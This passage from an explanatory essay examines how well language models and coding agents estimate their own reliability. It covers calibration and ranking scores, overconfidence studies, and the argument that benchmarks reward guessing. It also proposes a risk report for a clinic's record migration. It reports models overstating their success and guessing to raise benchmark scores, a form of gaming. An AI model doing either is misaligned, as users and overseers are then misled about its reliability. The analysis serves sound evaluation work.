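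Developers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date was stated without any doubt, but the disagreement among them shows that the model had no settled answer. This method misses any error that the model repeats every time, just as an ensemble of segmentation networks misses any error that all its networks share.

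A third option is to train a separate predictor on past outcomes, such as which lines of AI-written code programmers later changed. This needs a record of outcomes, but the predictor can learn about mistakes that the original model makes with full confidence.

### Calibration and ranking need separate tests

A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 60% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated, but those confidence values are useless for deciding which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured with the same ranking score used for uncertainty maps, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Published results for factual questions mostly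 lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

A model with a score in that range has to withhold many correct answers to make its errors rare. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a ranking score of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Out of 100 questions, the user would get 36 correct answers instead of 75. At a score of 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its correct answers, and the loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

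Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. A correction based on past results can lower predictions that run too high but, like temperature scaling, leaves their order unchanged. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code changes and predicted a 73% success rate on average, while the true rate was 35%. Fitting a curve from predicted to actual success cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The ranking score was 0.58 before the correction, and this kind of correction cannot raise it. An engineer could use the corrected values to estimate how many changes will fail, but they would be little help in identifying which ones.

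### Predicting success before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except within the Claude family. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

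In a second experiment, overconfidence cost money. Each model received nine offers of work, one at a time, and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore break even on average, and one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

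By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, and its profits rose even though its ability to rank tasks did not improve. It seems to have learned general caution rather than which tasks it would fail. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many offers it accepted and earned about nothing. A model with even a modest ability to rank tasks makes a profit once it declines enough of them. If it accepts half the offers and succeeds at 65% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per offer.

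The models' decisions were broadly consistent with their own estimates, so Barkan and colleagues attribute the losses to inaccurate estimates. However, a success always earned $1 and a failure always cost $1, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have become more selective if a failure had cost $9.

Overconfidence persists in more recent tests. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, overestimated its chance by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance by 38 and 41 points. All the models gave lower estimates for the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell by more.

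In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Subtracting 20 percentage points from every confidence estimate would therefore improve the estimates for hard tasks but worsen those for the easiest, so each type of task needs its own correction.

### Predicting success during and after a task

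A model that has done half the work should predict the result better than one that has only read the instructions. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 programming tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. One agent did the work, and a separate agent running the same model assessed it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
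| Average prediction after seeing the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Ranking score before any work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking score after seeing the finished code | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ranking score after instructions to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the agents' estimates and may have made them slightly worse. With 100 tasks, the differences in ranking are not statistically significant, but they point the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewing agent more confident and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the estimated chance of success before any work was 45%, with a warning that a setting's exact name might be hard to find. After seeing the code, the agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

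Asking the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code about equally, so a correction based on past results would correct the overconfidence better. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates for bad code more, which would help rank good code above bad, but those differences could also be due to chance.

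Agreement between models was weak evidence that a prediction was right. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, usually that the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Claude's average confidence also fell as it worked, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. But it fell about as far on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so an engineer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would not reliably single out the tasks that were going to fail.

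Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every action on 499 programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after their first action. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work instead of a separate reviewer. Whether stated confidence rises or falls may therefore depend more on which model is asked, and when, than on how the work is going.

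### Why tests can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages overconfidence. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, which is higher than the score for "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

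Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first abstains, and the second guesses and gets 10 right. The usual grading counts only correct answers, so the first model scores 60 and the second scores 70. A developer who selects or trains for the higher score will end up with the model that guesses.

Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions of existing benchmarks, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score of an answer is

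*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the honest model in the example still gets 60 and the guesser gets 70 − 90, or −20. This is the same rule that sets a treatment margin from the cost of each error.

Counting false claims can change which system looks best. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) scored AI agents on whether they fulfilled financial requests, then deducted points for claims that outside evidence refuted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7.58 points and fell from first place to fourth, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first. Some neighbouring ranks may differ only by chance, but the original ranking would not have shown a buyer how often the leading system made false claims.

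### Objections to the proposal

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false information, a lack of knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. Their argument shows that guessing maximizes the score under the usual grading, but not how much false information would disappear under a different grading system.

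*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a language model cannot know when to abstain because it cannot detect when its answer lacks a basis. Ranking scores of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions count against the strong form of this claim, because a model with no such ability would score 0.5. The objection fits much better with the programming results, where scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.64.

OpenAI's paper summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but the simulation by Yona and colleagues shows that abstaining can deprive the user of half of the correct answers.

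Users might not accept an assistant that often declines to answer. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that people would quickly leave one that replied "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. It compares this to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. But a chatbot is used differently from an air-quality display, and a lawyer who has to answer for a false citation may well prefer no answer to a wrong one. The article also objects that estimating confidence takes more computing. How much more depends on the method. Generating twenty answers takes about twenty times as much computing as generating one, but a single follow-up question adds little.

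Moon's results are more troubling for the proposal because they come from testing it. Moon asked 12 versions of four small open models short factual questions, with a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The explicit option to abstain therefore affected the models' replies far more than the required confidence did.

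Moon then told the models the probability that a given answer was correct and asked whether to give it, so they did not have to estimate that probability themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. A model that responded only gradually, but in the right places, would have scored about 0.22. Larger models may do better. In a case study by Kalai and others that Moon cites, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had never answered.

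Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. It withholds the answer if an adjusted confidence value is below *t*, so raising the threshold can never produce more answers. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than offering "I abstain". The volume ranges for meningiomas failed similarly on scans from a second hospital.

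Training may also teach a model when to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. However, such a model may not follow thresholds that were absent from its training. One of Moon's models, trained on answers chosen for particular thresholds, did not follow new ones consistently.

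### What readers take from the answer

A well-calibrated confidence value helps only if it reaches the reader. Steyvers and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from language models with the models' ordinary explanations, asked how likely each answer was to be correct, and compared those judgements with the models' own confidence. The models' confidence was much closer to the true accuracy than the readers' judgements were, for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, readers erred mainly by trusting the answers too much. The explanations therefore failed to convey useful information that the models had about their own reliability.

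A language model can express uncertainty by hedging, but if it begins every answer with "I may be wrong", readers can't tell which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues propose that a model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" when it might well give a conflicting one. Developers don't need to know the correct answer to test this. They can ask the same question many times and compare the model's wording with how often its answers agree.

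Such a hedge accurately reports the model's consistency, but the reader also wants to know how often its answers are right. If answers that a model repeats nine times out of ten are right only 70% of the time, "I am confident" would correctly reflect that consistency and still mislead the user. Yona and colleagues accept that these confident mistakes would remain, and say that only more knowledge can remove them. The hedge would therefore need to come with an accuracy figure based on graded answers, such as "answers like this are right about 7 times in 10".

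A fair test of hedging would follow the lesson from radiotherapy and separately count how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. If hedges reduce acceptance of wrong and right answers equally, they have only made readers more suspicious.

#### Highlighting doubtful code

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared three versions of an AI code-completion tool in a preregistered study with 30 programmers. The first version showed the suggested code without highlights. The second highlighted the pieces of code to which the model had given the lowest probability. The third highlighted the pieces that a separate model predicted programmers would edit.

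The programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits with highlights from the edit predictor. Highlights based on the model's own probabilities did not help, probably because code can be improbable without being wrong. If "total", "sum" and "result" would all work equally well as a variable name, the model may give each a probability of about a third. It may also write "less than" with 95% probability where the program needs "less than or equal to". Highlighting low-probability code would then mark the harmless name but not the bug.

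This result is old for a fast-moving technology and comes from a small sample of 30 people, but its main lesson doesn't depend on the model. A highlight should mark where a person needs to act, which isn't the same as where the model is uncertain about its next word. With "more targeted" editing, programmers who concentrate on the highlights may also look less carefully elsewhere, as the oncologists in Lund may have done with their uncertainty map. Participants also asked for explanations of the highlights and for control over the threshold. Explanations could help them judge whether highlighted code is really wrong, but control over the threshold lets each programmer decide how much code goes unmarked.

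### An uneven edge

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows why using a model only for easy tasks is an unreliable way to avoid these difficulties. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

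The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, so in about one family in seven they sometimes failed a problem they could solve. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

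These figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure looked absurd. But the test does show that models are weak at visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and where extra reasoning time helped much less than on text. Models of this kind have also reached gold-medal standard at the world finals of a programming contest, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

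"97% accurate on simple questions" is incomplete in the same way as "90% confidence" beside a tumour outline. The user also needs to know whether the figure refers to one try or every try. Someone asking a single question can use the single-try figure, but a company that will run the same task thousands of times needs to know how consistently the model succeeds on each type of task.

### A report for a twenty-step plan

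An agent that rarely fails at any one step can still often fail at a long task. If a plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 98% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. As with the stretches of an outline, this chance is higher if failures tend to occur together.

From that overall figure, the user can tell that the plan needs checking, but not where. Suppose instead that 17 of the steps are 99.5% likely to succeed and three are only 90% likely. The whole plan still has a 67% chance of success. If somebody checks the three weak steps and corrects 80% of the failures there, the chance rises to 86%. In the plan where every step is 98% likely to succeed, checking three steps equally well would raise it only to 70%. Naming the weak steps helps a lot when they really are weaker than the others, which depends on how well the agent ranks them.

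A useful report would give the overall chance of success, the steps most likely to fail, a way to check each of them, and the result that should stop the work. In the invented example below, an agent is moving a clinic's records to a new system.

| Step | Chance of success | Check | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Merge duplicate patient records | 90% | A clerk compares 50 merged records with the originals | Any merge is wrong |
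| 11. Convert repeating appointments | 90% | Software counts each patient's appointments in both systems | Any count differs |
| 15. Copy allergy warnings | 90% | A nurse compares the warnings of 50 patients | Any warning is missing |
| 20. Delete the old records | 99.5% | A manager reviews the three checks and a week of normal use | The manager has not approved it |

Step 20, deleting the old records, is on the list even though it is very likely to work. When the agent reaches it, there is still about a 13% chance that an earlier error has gone undetected, and the old records are the only means of correcting it. Because the deletion cannot be undone, the agent should stop there however confident it is.

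Checking a sample of merged records can also miss errors. If 3% of the records are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of including at least one wrong record. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 39%, so a clinic that cannot accept that error rate needs a larger sample.

The percentages should come from earlier runs of the same kind of step, because agents overestimate their own success. If the three weak steps succeed only 70% of the time, the plan's chance of success without checks is 31% instead of 67%. The stopping points should be results that someone can observe, such as a missing warning. A fall in the agent's stated confidence is a poor trigger, because Kaddour and colleagues found the same fall in successful and failed work.

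If there are no earlier runs of a step, the report should mark it "not assessed" and omit the percentage, because readers could not tell an unsupported percentage from the others in the table.

### What carries over from maps and surgery

High confidence in each step of a plan does not imply high confidence in the whole plan, just as high confidence in each part of an outline does not imply high confidence in the whole outline. This follows from arithmetic and needs no new experiment. People may still not do the calculation, and they could easily mistake a row of twenty steps marked green for a safe plan. Printing the plan's overall chance of success at the top is a simple precaution.

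Readers may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, though this is less certain. Viewers of hurricane maps treated places outside the cone as safer than they were, and readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted plain answers too much. But neither experiment tested whether highlighting one doubtful sentence makes people check the sentences around it less. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a text, highlighting a doubtful sentence for only some readers, and comparing how many errors each group finds in the other sentences.

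A sharp line between supported and unsupported tasks may also produce a containment effect, where people check too little on tasks just inside the line. No experiment described here has measured this effect for language models. A test would need pairs of tasks on which the model is about equally reliable, with one labelled as inside its competence and the other as outside, to isolate the label's effect on how much people check. We also don't know whether readers who see several sampled answers give too much weight to the one that matches their own view, as students gave too much weight to a storm track that crossed the oil rig.

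Distance between requests to a language model is harder to define than distance on a map. People can measure how far a town is from the edge of a forecast cone, and a surgeon can measure 5 mm from a tumour, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a lease for a flat in London is from a lease for a shop in Leeds, or to tell which is closer to the model's training data. Developers can compute a distance between two requests, but as with the area of applicability, the result depends on which features they choose to compare.

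Nearness is also a less reliable guide for tasks than for physical locations. Two points a millimetre apart in the brain usually lie in the same tissue, so a boundary drawn between measurements is a reasonable guess. The questions within each family that Kelly and colleagues wrote are about as close together as tasks can be, yet strong models solved some and failed others. Rewording a task may also move it across the boundary of a model's competence, whereas describing a town differently doesn't change its location.

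A radiotherapy planner who doubts a tumour outline can add a 5 mm margin around it. A language model's task has no outline to widen, so users have to allow for error in other ways, such as adding a check, assigning a smaller job or choosing a step that someone can reverse. The closest thing to a map of a model's competence is a list of task types with its results on each. An entry such as "38 of 40 earlier contracts correct" is compatible with a true success rate from about 83% to 99%. It applies only if the next contract resembles those 40, and someone who knows contracts has to judge whether it does.
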